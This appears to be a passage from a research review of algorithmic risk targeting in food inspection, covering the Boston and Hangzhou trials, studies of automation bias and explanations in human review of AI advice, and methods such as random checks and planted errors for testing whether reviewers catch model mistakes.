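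The simple algorithm did almost as well as the complex one. The trial was too small to show which was better, since the true difference could be about four points in either direction. Still, an inspectorate could explain the simple ranking in one sentence. Kim and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from using any data at all.

The table can also be used to estimate roughly how much the inspectors' choices lowered the average points per visit. Their 280 visits averaged 9.2 points. If they had visited the same share of restaurants in every row, as the shuffled list was meant to ensure, the average would have been 10.3, or 12 percent higher. If they had visited only restaurants that at least one algorithm had picked, it would have been 13.0, or 41 percent higher. Both estimates assume that the restaurants the inspectors skipped were as dirty as those they visited in the same row.

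### Did the inspectors have other reasons?

Inspectors have other aims besides finding the most violations. A restaurant with a slightly lower risk may be a better choice if it is nearby or long overdue for a visit. In their draft, Glaeser and colleagues therefore checked whether the inspectors had accepted finding fewer violations to meet another aim.

The researchers looked at travel first, because inspectors' most common reason for departing from the list was that it ignored distance. For each trip, they compared the distance to the inspector's next restaurant with the distance to the nearest unvisited one that an algorithm had picked. The algorithm's restaurant was often closer.

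The restaurants the inspectors picked had last been inspected an average of 181 days earlier, compared with 165 days for the simple algorithm's picks and 153 for the complex one's, but these gaps could be due to chance. The inspectors were no better at picking restaurants with serious violations, as their picks averaged 1.1 violations of the most serious kind, compared with about 1.5 for the algorithms' picks. The inspectors also didn't clearly favour popular restaurants, where a violation could affect more people.

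These checks are useful, but each covers only one aim. An inspector who sensibly combines a short route with a few overdue visits might not stand out on either measure. The travel check also covers only single trips, and going to the nearest restaurant next can make the whole day's route longer. In the published version, Kim and colleagues put the finding more mildly, writing that inspectors departed from the recommendations partly to serve other aims, but without substantially improving on them overall.

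The draft suggests another explanation, which the researchers could not confirm. People involved in the trial said inspectors believed that chains, seafood restaurants, older businesses and cheaper ones had more violations. The restaurants on the inspectors' lists had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 3.2 and 1.7 years for those on the simple and complex algorithms' lists. A belief about older restaurants isn't the kind of knowledge that justifies an override, because the department could test it against years of its own records, and an analyst could add the restaurant's age to a model if it helped.

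If distance was the main complaint, the city could also have grouped each list by street or neighbourhood, giving inspectors one less reason to depart from it.

### Were the skipped restaurants cleaner?

Inspectors skipped 148 restaurants that only an algorithm had picked, and nobody knows how clean those were. This is the weakest point in the evidence. If the inspectors recognised and skipped the clean ones, the 57 they did visit were unusually dirty, and the comparison makes the algorithms look better than they were.

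Skipping restaurants on the algorithms' lists would have done no harm if those restaurants averaged no more than 6.8 points, the same as the inspectors' own picks. The draft tests whether inspectors skipped the cleaner restaurants by checking whether they favoured those near the top of the lists, and finds that they did not. But a restaurant's position within the top 20 had almost no relation to the violations found there, so inspectors could have chosen the dirtiest ones without the test detecting it.

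It still seems unlikely that inspectors improved on the model when they overruled it. They would have needed to tell restaurants with almost 12 points from those with fewer than 7, and inspectors who could do that should have produced better lists of their own.

Inspectors also skipped some restaurants without deciding against them. They visited 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the lists, and some inspectors may have started with the places they had already planned to visit and run out of time.

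The department never told the inspectors that an algorithm was involved, because it wanted to avoid algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine. It presented the lists as a "new way of doing inspections" and said that its data team had added restaurants more likely to have violations. INSEAD (2024), the business school where Kim works, summarises the study under the heading "Managers often ignore AI recommendations", though the inspectors were not told that the recommendations came from AI.

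The inspectors also saw no scores or reasons. An inspector could recognise an added restaurant only because she hadn't ranked it herself, and she couldn't know that such restaurants would yield about five more points. The trial therefore measures how inspectors treat an unexplained list, but not whether explanations would have changed their minds. For the simple algorithm, a reason such as "average of 14 points at the last five inspections" would have been easy to print next to the name.

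Inspectors who heard from the department that the added restaurants were more likely to have violations may have looked harder there, which would have raised the algorithms' averages.

### What other departments do

Kim and colleagues also interviewed 55 inspection departments. Some had tried using data to set priorities, and all gave inspectors considerable freedom to decide.

The draft describes an earlier set of 29 interviews in more detail. Seven departments had used an algorithm, and those that had tried sophisticated ones had gone back to something simpler. More than 70 percent rated the importance of inspectors' discretion 4 or 5 out of 5. In one department with 36 inspectors, 39 percent never used the algorithm's recommendations and only four inspectors used them every week. The inspectors didn't seem hostile to the tool, since only 6 percent told the department it was not useful.

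When managers didn't use data, it was often because they thought they had too little of it or lacked the technical skill. But all 29 departments had records of past inspections, the only data Boston's simple algorithm needed.

Boston experimented with targeting for a few more years and then stopped. According to the draft, the department went back to prioritizing by the number of visits due and by complaints.

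### Graded scores become a yes-or-no rule in Hangzhou

Officials in Hangzhou did see the model's scores. The table shows how they divided the batches among types of food outlet under each of the two plans Wang and colleagues compared. The same team collected the samples for both plans.

| Place | Own plan: batches (failed) | Plan with scores: batches (failed) | Score in the results table | Score in the text |
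|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers' markets | 37 (7) | 15 (3) | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Small grocery stores | 4 (0) | 15 (1) | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Other places | 2 (0) | 15 (3) | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Small restaurants | 8 (1) | 13 (1) | 0.86 | |
| Medium restaurants | 8 (1) | 14 (2) | 0.73 | |
| Large restaurants | 4 (0) | 14 (1) | 0.61 | |
| Wholesale markets | 14 (0) | 14 (0) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Fresh food stores | 23 (0) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
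| Supermarkets | 0 | 0 | 0.01–0.02 | |
| Total | 100 (9) | 100 (11) | | |

The standard error of the two-point difference between the plans is

√(0.11 × 0.89 / 100 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 100) ≈ 0.042

or 4.2 points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95 percent interval from about −6 to +10 points. The scores could therefore have made the officials' plan noticeably worse or a good deal better. To detect a true difference of two points reliably, the researchers would have needed about 3,500 batches under each plan.

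The officials used the model's scores as a yes-or-no test, with a threshold of about 0.1. They assigned no batches to places below it and between 13 and 15 to every place above it, which Wang and colleagues think wasted some of the model's value.

The paper gives two versions of the scores, and how serious the mistake was depends on which one the officials saw. In the text, small grocery stores score 0.54 and farmers' markets 0.89, so an equal split of batches looks careless. In the results table, they score 0.92 and 0.99, so 15 batches each is reasonable. Only the wholesale markets, which score 0.18 in both versions, clearly got too many.

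Officials also can't tell from the scores alone whether 0.99 deserves slightly more samples than 0.61 or five times as many. Across both plans, about one batch in five from the farmers' markets failed, so the score was not the chance of a failure.

The officials' own plan worked well at farmers' markets. Without the model's scores, they allocated 37 batches there and found seven of their nine failures. With the scores, they cut those batches to 15. The model was more helpful for fresh food stores, where the officials had allocated 23 batches and found no failures.

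With hindsight, a better plan would have combined the two. If the officials had kept 37 batches at farmers' markets and spread the other 63 over restaurants, small groceries and other places, with none for wholesale markets or fresh food stores, they would have found 13 or 14 failures at the rates in the table. This figure is optimistic because it uses the same results to design the plan and to judge it. But it suggests that the officials had useful knowledge and lost the benefit of it when they spread the batches evenly.

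### The case for letting inspectors decide

Managers in the American interviews mostly defended discretion by pointing to what inspectors know. One said that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections around the start of the season, when they are busier and more likely to fall behind on hygiene. This is sensible, but a model could use the baseball calendar too. The argument for discretion is stronger when inspectors learn something that no database contains, such as when a chef mentions that the cold store broke down last night.

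Research on other kinds of inspection shows that officials' knowledge can be valuable. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India that doubled its inspections at some industrial plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers estimate that the inspections the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants. But the study compared the regulator's choices with random selection, so it does not show whether food inspectors can improve on a model.

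In a tax experiment in Senegal, inspectors chose half of the year's audits and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm chose the rest. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues report in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that the algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47 percent less evasion. Another version of the paper gives 18 points and 89 percent, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the inspectors' selections did better in both.

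The opposite happened when officials in Senegal's capital valued buildings for property tax. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, found that algorithms made the valuations significantly more accurate and fairer. The difference may arise because a building's size and location are easy to record, while a tax evader tries to keep the important facts out of the records. Food inspection involves both recorded facts, such as a restaurant's history, and hidden ones, such as a dishonest trader's relabelling of meat.

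Inspections also prevent violations, an effect neither food trial measured. If owners in the invented district realise that a low score means no visit, some may become careless. With the 20 random swaps, the district detected five fewer violations. The swaps would be worthwhile if the possibility of a visit prevented more than five violations among the 800 businesses, which means keeping their violation rate from rising from 5 percent to about 5.6 percent. The Indian result is a reason for caution, since many extra random visits had little effect. If the aim is unpredictability, drawing names at random would work better than relying on an officer's habits.

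Discretion can also spread inspections more fairly. Boston ranked restaurants separately in each ward, so no ward could lose all its visits to another. A citywide ranking could send most inspectors to a few neighbourhoods, and a manager might reasonably move ten visits to a district that would otherwise get almost none. At the average rates above, this would result in two or three fewer detections.

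The Boston algorithms also raised a question of fairness. In the 2019 version of their paper, Glaeser and colleagues report that the algorithms picked restaurants with ethnic cuisine more often than inspectors did, and chains less often. They note that some departments are sensitive about this, and that inspectors who pursue fairness are not necessarily making bad decisions. But if each inspector corrects for it privately, nobody can tell whether she is protecting small immigrant businesses from a biased list or acting on her own prejudice. A department that wants to limit such differences should do so openly, with the same rule for everyone.

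Finally, the trials treat recorded violations as the truth, but these records depend partly on how strict each inspector is, as they did in Chicago. Ranking within wards reduces this problem in Boston. The points are also crude, since Boston's most serious category gives five points each to inadequate refrigeration and a menu without an allergy notice. Many people would approve of an inspector who passed over three missing notices to reach one warm refrigerator, but she would score ten points worse in the data.

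In GovTech's *Analytics with a Side of Discretion*, Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, argues that officials should have more discretion, provided they record their "documented exceptions". He is thinking mainly of inspectors who face a rule that doesn't fit a particular kitchen, but the idea applies equally well to choosing which businesses to visit. An officer who departs from the model's ranking would write down what she did and why. A colleague who reads "customer reported rats on Tuesday" can see that the model didn't have this information. If the reason is "seafood restaurant", an analyst can check the department's records to see whether seafood restaurants really are worse.

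## Do explanations help reviewers notice errors?

An officer can give a good reason for departing from a model's ranking only if she notices that the ranking is wrong. Developers hope explanations will help her notice. No published controlled study appears to have tested this with food inspectors. The field trials in Boston and Hangzhou come close, but neither gave officials any reasons for the model's choices.

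*Consistency and cognitive influences on the expert judgement of Environmental Health Officers* (Nieboer, Reader and Leardini, 2015) describes the closest experiment with food inspectors, though it involved no AI. Thirty-five British officers inspected two staffed kitchens at the London School of Economics for 30 minutes each. The researchers told half the officers that the first kitchen had received a hygiene rating of 2 at its last inspection, and the other half that it had received a 5. The two groups' own ratings did not differ significantly.

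This is mildly reassuring about the FSA's abandoned tool, whose manager had worried that a low predicted rating would influence the inspection. But with about 17 officers in each group, the experiment would more likely than not have missed a difference of half a rating point. The officers were also unusually experienced and knew the research was about consistency.

They disagreed widely about the second kitchen, rating it from 0 to 4, mainly because they differed in how much confidence they had in its management. Such disagreement makes research on explanations harder. Researchers need to know the right answer to count how many of a model's errors an inspector notices, and experienced officers may not agree on one for a whole kitchen. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other fields.

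### Accepting more advice or noticing more errors

An explanation can make a reviewer accept correct advice more often, wrong advice more often, or both. If it does both equally, she notices fewer errors, but her overall accuracy may still rise.

Suppose a reviewer accepts 70 percent of correct flags and 50 percent of wrong ones. If explanations make every flag more convincing and raise both rates by ten percentage points, she will accept 80 percent of the correct flags and 60 percent of the wrong ones.

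| | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations | Wrong flags rejected without explanations | Wrong flags rejected with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right on 160 of 200 flags | 132 | 144 | 20 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Model right on 60 of 200 flags | 112 | 104 | 70 of 140 | 56 of 140 |

If c is the share of flags that are right and δ is the rise in both acceptance rates, her accuracy changes by

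cδ − (1 − c)δ = (2c − 1)δ

This is positive whenever the model is right more than half the time. An experiment with a fairly accurate model can therefore show that explanations improved decisions even though people caught fewer of the model's mistakes. In the invented district, where only 30 percent of the businesses on the list are in violation, the same explanations would make the reviewer's decisions worse. The experiments most useful to an inspectorate are those that give separate results for cases where the advice was wrong.

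### What people do with wrong advice

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested AI explanations with 450 people in Germany. Participants looked through a mock social media feed, reported illegal posts and chose which provision of German law each post broke. One group worked without AI. Another saw one recommended provision with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. Everyone in the two AI groups received correct help with one illegal post and misleading help with another.

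| | Chose the right provision when the AI was right | Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The misleading help pointed both groups to the same wrong provision, but people who saw arguments on both sides chose correctly far more often. They did slightly worse when the AI was right, although that difference could be due to chance. If both differences are real, showing arguments on both sides gives better results overall when the AI is wrong in more than about one case in seven. Many food safety tools are wrong more often than that about the cases they flag. New York's epidemiologist, for example, rejected 44 percent of the restaurant reviews that the software sent her.

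The task resembles an inspector's decision about which rule a business has broken, but the participants were not experts and could not inspect anything in person. They also took longer when using the arguments, a median of 3.9 minutes per decision compared with 3.4. An FDA entry reviewer with perhaps 20 seconds for each import line would not have time to read them.

Participants had the most trouble rejecting wrong advice when it named a closely related offence. An officer would probably have the same trouble with plausible errors. She might notice that a model has classified a fishmonger as a bakery, but miss that it has attributed another firm's violations to the fishmonger.

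Sekwenz and colleagues also had coders rate the reasons participants wrote for their reports. Neither kind of AI help made these reasons reliably better than those of people who worked alone. An inspectorate that has to justify its measures in writing shouldn't assume that good AI explanations will improve its officers' written justifications.

Since both AI groups saw reasons of some kind, the experiment can't show the effect of a recommendation without reasons. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by having more than 1,600 online workers judge beer and book reviews or answer law school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved the workers' results, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was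 right or wrong.

Explanations written by language models seem to have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on the AI's predictions when a language model explained them, but their average accuracy did not improve. Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy when they read persuasive explanations than when they read neutral ones or saw only the prediction. This is a reason to be careful with assistants such as the FDA's Elsa.

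There is less evidence about feature attribution, the kind of explanation most food researchers use for risk scores. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) notes that researchers still know too little about how these explanations affect people's accuracy, particularly with data in tables. It cites an experiment on predicting people's incomes in which feature-based explanations tended to make participants rely more on the AI when it was wrong.

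### Making the reviewer decide first

People may accept advice that comes with an explanation because reading the explanation feels like checking the advice. One remedy is to have reviewers form their own opinions before they see the model's advice.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or click to request it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than designs that simply displayed an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

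Other ways of making people think harder have had mixed results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which 108 people made decisions about managing diabetes. Questions from the AI encouraged reflection but often led to worse decisions because they increased mental effort.

An inspectorate could wait to show officials the model's result until they have formed their own opinion, at least where they already form one. Boston's inspectors ranked their restaurants before they received the combined list, and a veterinarian could examine a carcass before seeing the camera's result. This adds little work in an abattoir, where the law already requires someone to inspect every carcass. It would take much longer at a port, where a reviewer who first had to assess each shipment herself would lose most of the time the model saves her.

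### How officials respond to scores

Most of these experiments used members of the public, who had no professional knowledge to check the advice against. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested people more like inspectors. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return, so the researchers knew how well each had performed. Each professional's pay depended on the performance of one of the applicants they had chosen.

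About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest received advice from a model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. They also showed both groups that received advice how each characteristic raised or lowered an applicant's grade, so a professional could see a minus sign next to "Female".

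The professionals followed the two models equally, and neither very closely. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. The advice still changed the results. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those advised by the model that ignored gender treated men and women about equally, and those advised by the biased model favoured men.

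The model's bias therefore affected the decisions despite the explanation and the warning. But the biased model was also the more accurate one on the researchers' data, and most professionals would have earned more by following it, so this is not quite a failure to notice an error. The experiment also doesn't show whether the explanations helped or harmed, because everyone who had AI advice saw them.

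The setting resembles an inspectorate's in that professionals receive a score based on tabular data and are free to override it. If the FSA's tool had shown officers that the number of foreign-born residents lowered a takeaway's predicted rating, some might have disregarded the prediction, but the experiment suggests that it could still have influenced their plans.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for automation bias in decisions about whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, people followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear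 in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants.

Only the experiment with the public found that participants followed advice selectively, although writers sometimes cite this work as evidence that civil servants do so. The researchers suggest that the civil servants were more alert to discrimination because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had just become public. If so, vigilance can depend on recent events and may not last.

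In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional judgement. This selectivity was not due to stereotypes, and explanations had no effect on the officers' trust.

Officers like these can catch an error that contradicts their experience, but not one they would have made themselves. This matters for models that learn inspectors' habits, as Chicago's did. If a department's inspectors have long cited seafood restaurants more readily than others, they will probably believe a ranking that puts seafood restaurants at the top.

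*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2022) gives more support to explanations. Its experiment compared government decisions made with no algorithm, with written business rules, and with machine learning, and included some wrong suggestions. Explainable AI combined with experience helped people detect them, although even experienced people missed some. The business rules resemble those in the FDA's PREDICT, where an entry reviewer can check the rules against the file.

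### Judges and child welfare screeners

Two studies of real decisions show what can happen when officials override a score. Neither tested explanations, but they help identify who can notice an error.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. A defendant can only miss a court date or commit a new offence if the judge releases him, so the researchers developed a method to account for this problem, known as selective labels. They found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

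The better judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. An officer planning restaurant visits faces a similar choice, and also learns the outcome for only some of her cases. But a judge can learn about the defendant at a hearing, while the officer may know only what is in a café's file. She probably has fewer chances to improve on the score, unless she learns something new from a complaint or a colleague.

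De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) report a more favourable result in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Staff on a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

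They did not necessarily recognise the fault. They had heard the caller's allegations, which the score did not take into account, and could look up the family's records themselves. This information conflicted with the score more often when the score was wrong. A food officer who takes a complaint by telephone is in a similar position, but an officer who sees a predicted rating for a takeaway that nobody has inspected has no independent source that might contradict the model.

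### Rare hazards and reliable models

Image reviewers have an advantage over these officials because they can look at the evidence itself, but research on mammograms suggests that these reviewers don't always trust what they see.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and sort them into standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

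| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A veterinarian who looks at a carcass photograph labelled "no lesion" has much the same task. With the carcass in front of her, she can also feel the organ or cut into it, which a radiologist can't do with a mammogram.

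Serious hazards are rare in food inspection, and people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. After many pictures without a tool, people stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

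Specialists can miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer to radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers, but only 12 percent when the same cases appeared in a test in which half the mammograms showed cancer.

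A detection model changes how common hazards are among the images a person reviews. In the earlier abattoir example, a veterinarian who reviews the carcasses flagged by the camera finds a lesion in about half of them, so she has good reason to keep looking carefully. Among the carcasses the camera passed, only about one in 500 has a lesion. If she had to check those too, she would be searching for something rarer than anything in the volunteers' pictures, knowing that the camera had already found no lesion. Participants in an FSA Science Council workshop wanted abattoir inspectors to resolve unusual cases and guard against drift, which is a gradual decline in a model's accuracy. Inspectors are well suited to resolving unusual cases that the camera flags, but much less suited to noticing a slow rise in the number of lesions it misses.

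A more accurate model may weaken human review further. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications with help from an AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and accepted its choice more often. They were less accurate than recruiters with the worse AI, who stayed alert and learned when to disagree. The difference came mainly from experienced recruiters.

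A more accurate camera can still be the better choice, because a bored veterinarian lets fewer lesions through behind a camera that finds 99 percent of them alone than behind one that finds 80 percent. But an authority that improves its camera can't assume that the veterinarian will keep catching the same share of the camera's errors.

### Can a rule that requires review do harm?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that they assume people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that research gives little support for this. He thinks the policies can also do harm, because they make a flawed tool seem acceptable on the grounds that a person will check it, and they let the agency blame the official who was supposed to catch the error when the tool causes harm. He proposes that before adopting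 an algorithm, an agency should justify using one at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and give the public a chance to review both.

Walter (2023) reached a similar conclusion about the draft AI Act, arguing that people should monitor AI only where they have proved effective at preventing harm in that case. He objected that the draft did not consider human error in supervision. The final Act partly addresses this, because Article 14 requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias. But awareness may not be enough, since the professionals in the Commission's experiment knew that the biased model could lead them to discriminate, and it still affected their choices.

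The FSA gave the kind of reassurance about its rating tool that Green criticises. Even so, the agency reportedly had ethical concerns about the tool, which it withdrew.

A large review of experiments supports part of Green's argument. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations did not significantly change this shortfall.

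The average combines two opposite results: the combination did 0.46 better than people alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. People seem to know when to rely on an AI mainly in tasks they are good at themselves. This is discouraging for restaurant targeting, where Boston's algorithms were better than inspectors at picking out bad restaurants. It is more encouraging for reading restaurant reviews, where an epidemiologist understands the text better than simple software does.

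Supporters of human review can reply that many of these experiments gave people only the data the model already had. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight is effective only if the overseer has enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The child welfare staff and the best judges had relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, unlike the participants in many of the experiments.

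Time and feedback matter too. People who saw arguments on both sides needed more time to use them. In interviews after the Commission's experiment, professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

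The reviewers described in earlier sections meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Reviewer | Information the model lacks | Time to use it | Learns the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemiologist reading flagged reviews | Yes, she can call the diner | Usually | Often, for flagged reviews |
| Officer planning restaurant visits | Sometimes, from complaints or local knowledge | Usually | Only for restaurants someone visits |
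| Veterinarian checking a camera's flags | Yes, she can examine the organ | Depends on the speed of the line | Yes for flagged carcasses, rarely for the others |
| FDA entry reviewer | Only if she asks for documents or an examination | Perhaps 20 to 80 seconds per line | Only if someone examines or samples the goods |

Reviewers can have the wrong intentions even where the other conditions hold. The professionals in the Commission's interviews put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A port reviewer whose managers praise faster processing has a similar reason not to question a low score. Every question delays a shipment, and she will rarely learn that she should have asked one.

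Green's argument is a reason not to treat this reviewer's approval as evidence that the scores are safe to rely on. It doesn't imply that the FDA should remove her, since she can still stop a shipment when a document is obviously wrong. If the agency wants to use her approval as evidence, it could give her fewer lines and more time for each, and send her the laboratory results for goods she released as well as for those she held.

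## How can an authority test whether its reviewers catch errors?

The number of times reviewers overrule a model is a poor measure of whether they catch its errors, though an authority that logs their decisions can easily count it. Two reviewers could each check 200 flags and reject ten, even if one worked carefully with a good model and the other rejected a poor model's flags at random.

| | Wrong flags among the 200 | Flags rejected | Wrong flags caught |
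|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, good model | 10 | 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Inattentive reviewer, poor model | 140 | 10 | 7 of 140 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 5 percent. A high rate would be no better evidence that a reviewer catches errors, because the second reviewer could reject 100 flags at random and throw out about 30 real violations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that one judge in ten improved on a bail algorithm, but a count of overrides could not have distinguished those judges from the rest.

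To judge its reviewers, an authority needs to know the truth about the cases where they agreed with the model as well as those where they disagreed. It can get this information in four ways.

### Random checks of what the model passed over

In the district with 1,000 businesses, the officer first makes her changes to the model's list of 200. The authority then inspects 100 of the remaining 800, chosen at random. If it chose them before she made her changes, the inspections would test the model but not her review.

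With 40 violators among the 800, inspectors would find about five. The uncertainty around a share p found in n visits is roughly

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For five in 100, the interval runs from about 2 to 11 percent, or 17 to 90 violators in the whole group. Visits to the listed businesses found 60, so the district could now say that it finds between 40 and 78 percent of its violators. That is a wide range, but because of selective labels the district previously had no estimate at all.

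Making all 100 random visits in one year would use half of the district's capacity. If it made 20 a year, it would find up to five fewer violators annually, and the loss would be smaller if those visits replaced only the lowest-ranked names on the list. Collecting 100 results would then take five years, during which both the model and the kitchens would change. Several similar districts could pool their results instead.

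Rare hazards require many more checks. If 300 random checks find nothing, the rate is probably below 1 percent. It takes about 1,500 clean checks to show that the rate is below 0.2 percent, which is about the rate of lesions among the carcasses that the abattoir camera passed.

Le, Waring and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive sampling method to monitor low-risk pathways with limited surveillance resources*, reduce this burden for border checks on pests by testing only whether the violation rate is still acceptably low. The authority sets a limit for the rate and uses past checks to estimate it. If N checks found y violations, the estimate is a Beta(y + 0.5, N − y + 0.5) distribution. The authority then sets a warning threshold below the limit, at the value that the rate is 95 percent certain to be under. After each new round of checks, the status is green if the rate is still 95 percent certain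 to be below the warning threshold, orange if it is 95 percent certain to be below the limit but not the threshold, and red otherwise. The recommended number of checks is just enough to give an orange or red result 95 percent of the time if the rate has risen above the limit.

In simulations, this method usually took fewer checks than earlier ones. But it needs past results that already show a low rate, and an inspectorate that has visited only high-scoring businesses doesn't have them.

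EU countries already combine risk-based and random checks for residues of veterinary medicines, though without AI. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1646* requires each country to have both a risk-based plan and a random sampling plan for domestic production, with about 8,000 random samples a year across the Union. If the random samples reveal illegal treatments, the country must revise its risk-based plan. For imports, the regulation requires only a risk-based plan.

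The results are in Salvatore and Vericat Ferrer (2026), in *Report for 2024 on the results from the monitoring of residues*. The previous year's results are in EFSA's *Veterinary drug residues in food* and Salvatore and Vericat Ferrer's earlier report.

| Year | Risk-based samples | Failed | Random samples | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 284,850 | 0.15% | 13,709 | 0.29% |
| 2024 | 266,477 | 0.16% | 10,165 | 0.22% |

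Random samples failed more often than targeted ones in both years. The gap in 2024 could be chance, but the one in 2023 is probably too large. The random plan covers a wide range of substances, including some that the risk-based plans may leave out, so these results don't prove that the targeting is useless. An authority that wants to judge a model this way should run the same tests on both groups.

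### Planted errors

Random checks reveal what the model and the reviewer both missed, including violations that no reviewer could have noticed from the file. An authority can measure how often reviewers notice errors that are detectable from the file by planting some. It takes old cases with known outcomes, gives them a wrong score or label, and mixes them into the reviewers' ordinary work. After a reviewer decides one of these cases, the software identifies it as a test before the decision can affect a real business.

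If a reviewer catches 24 of 40 planted errors, her rate is 60 percent, with an interval of roughly 45 to 74 percent. An FDA entry reviewer is estimated to spend 20 to 80 seconds per case, so 40 cases would take her between 13 and 53 minutes. Preparing convincing cases takes most of the effort. The authority also has to include old cases with correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 40 errors.

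Each planted error needs a clue that a reviewer could notice, such as another firm's violations in the file. If a restaurant's low score is wrong only because of mice that nobody has reported, the reviewer can't be expected to object. Many of the planted errors should be low scores for known violators, since missed violations are usually the more dangerous mistake. If those cases never reach a reviewer, as with imports that the FDA releases automatically, the authority knows without any statistics that its reviewers can't catch such errors.

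Airports have used this method for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes software that the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced to keep security staff alert. The software shows staff images of guns and other fictional threats and records their responses. In the usual version, it adds the threat to an X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was fake. If it was, she checks the bag again without the fake image.

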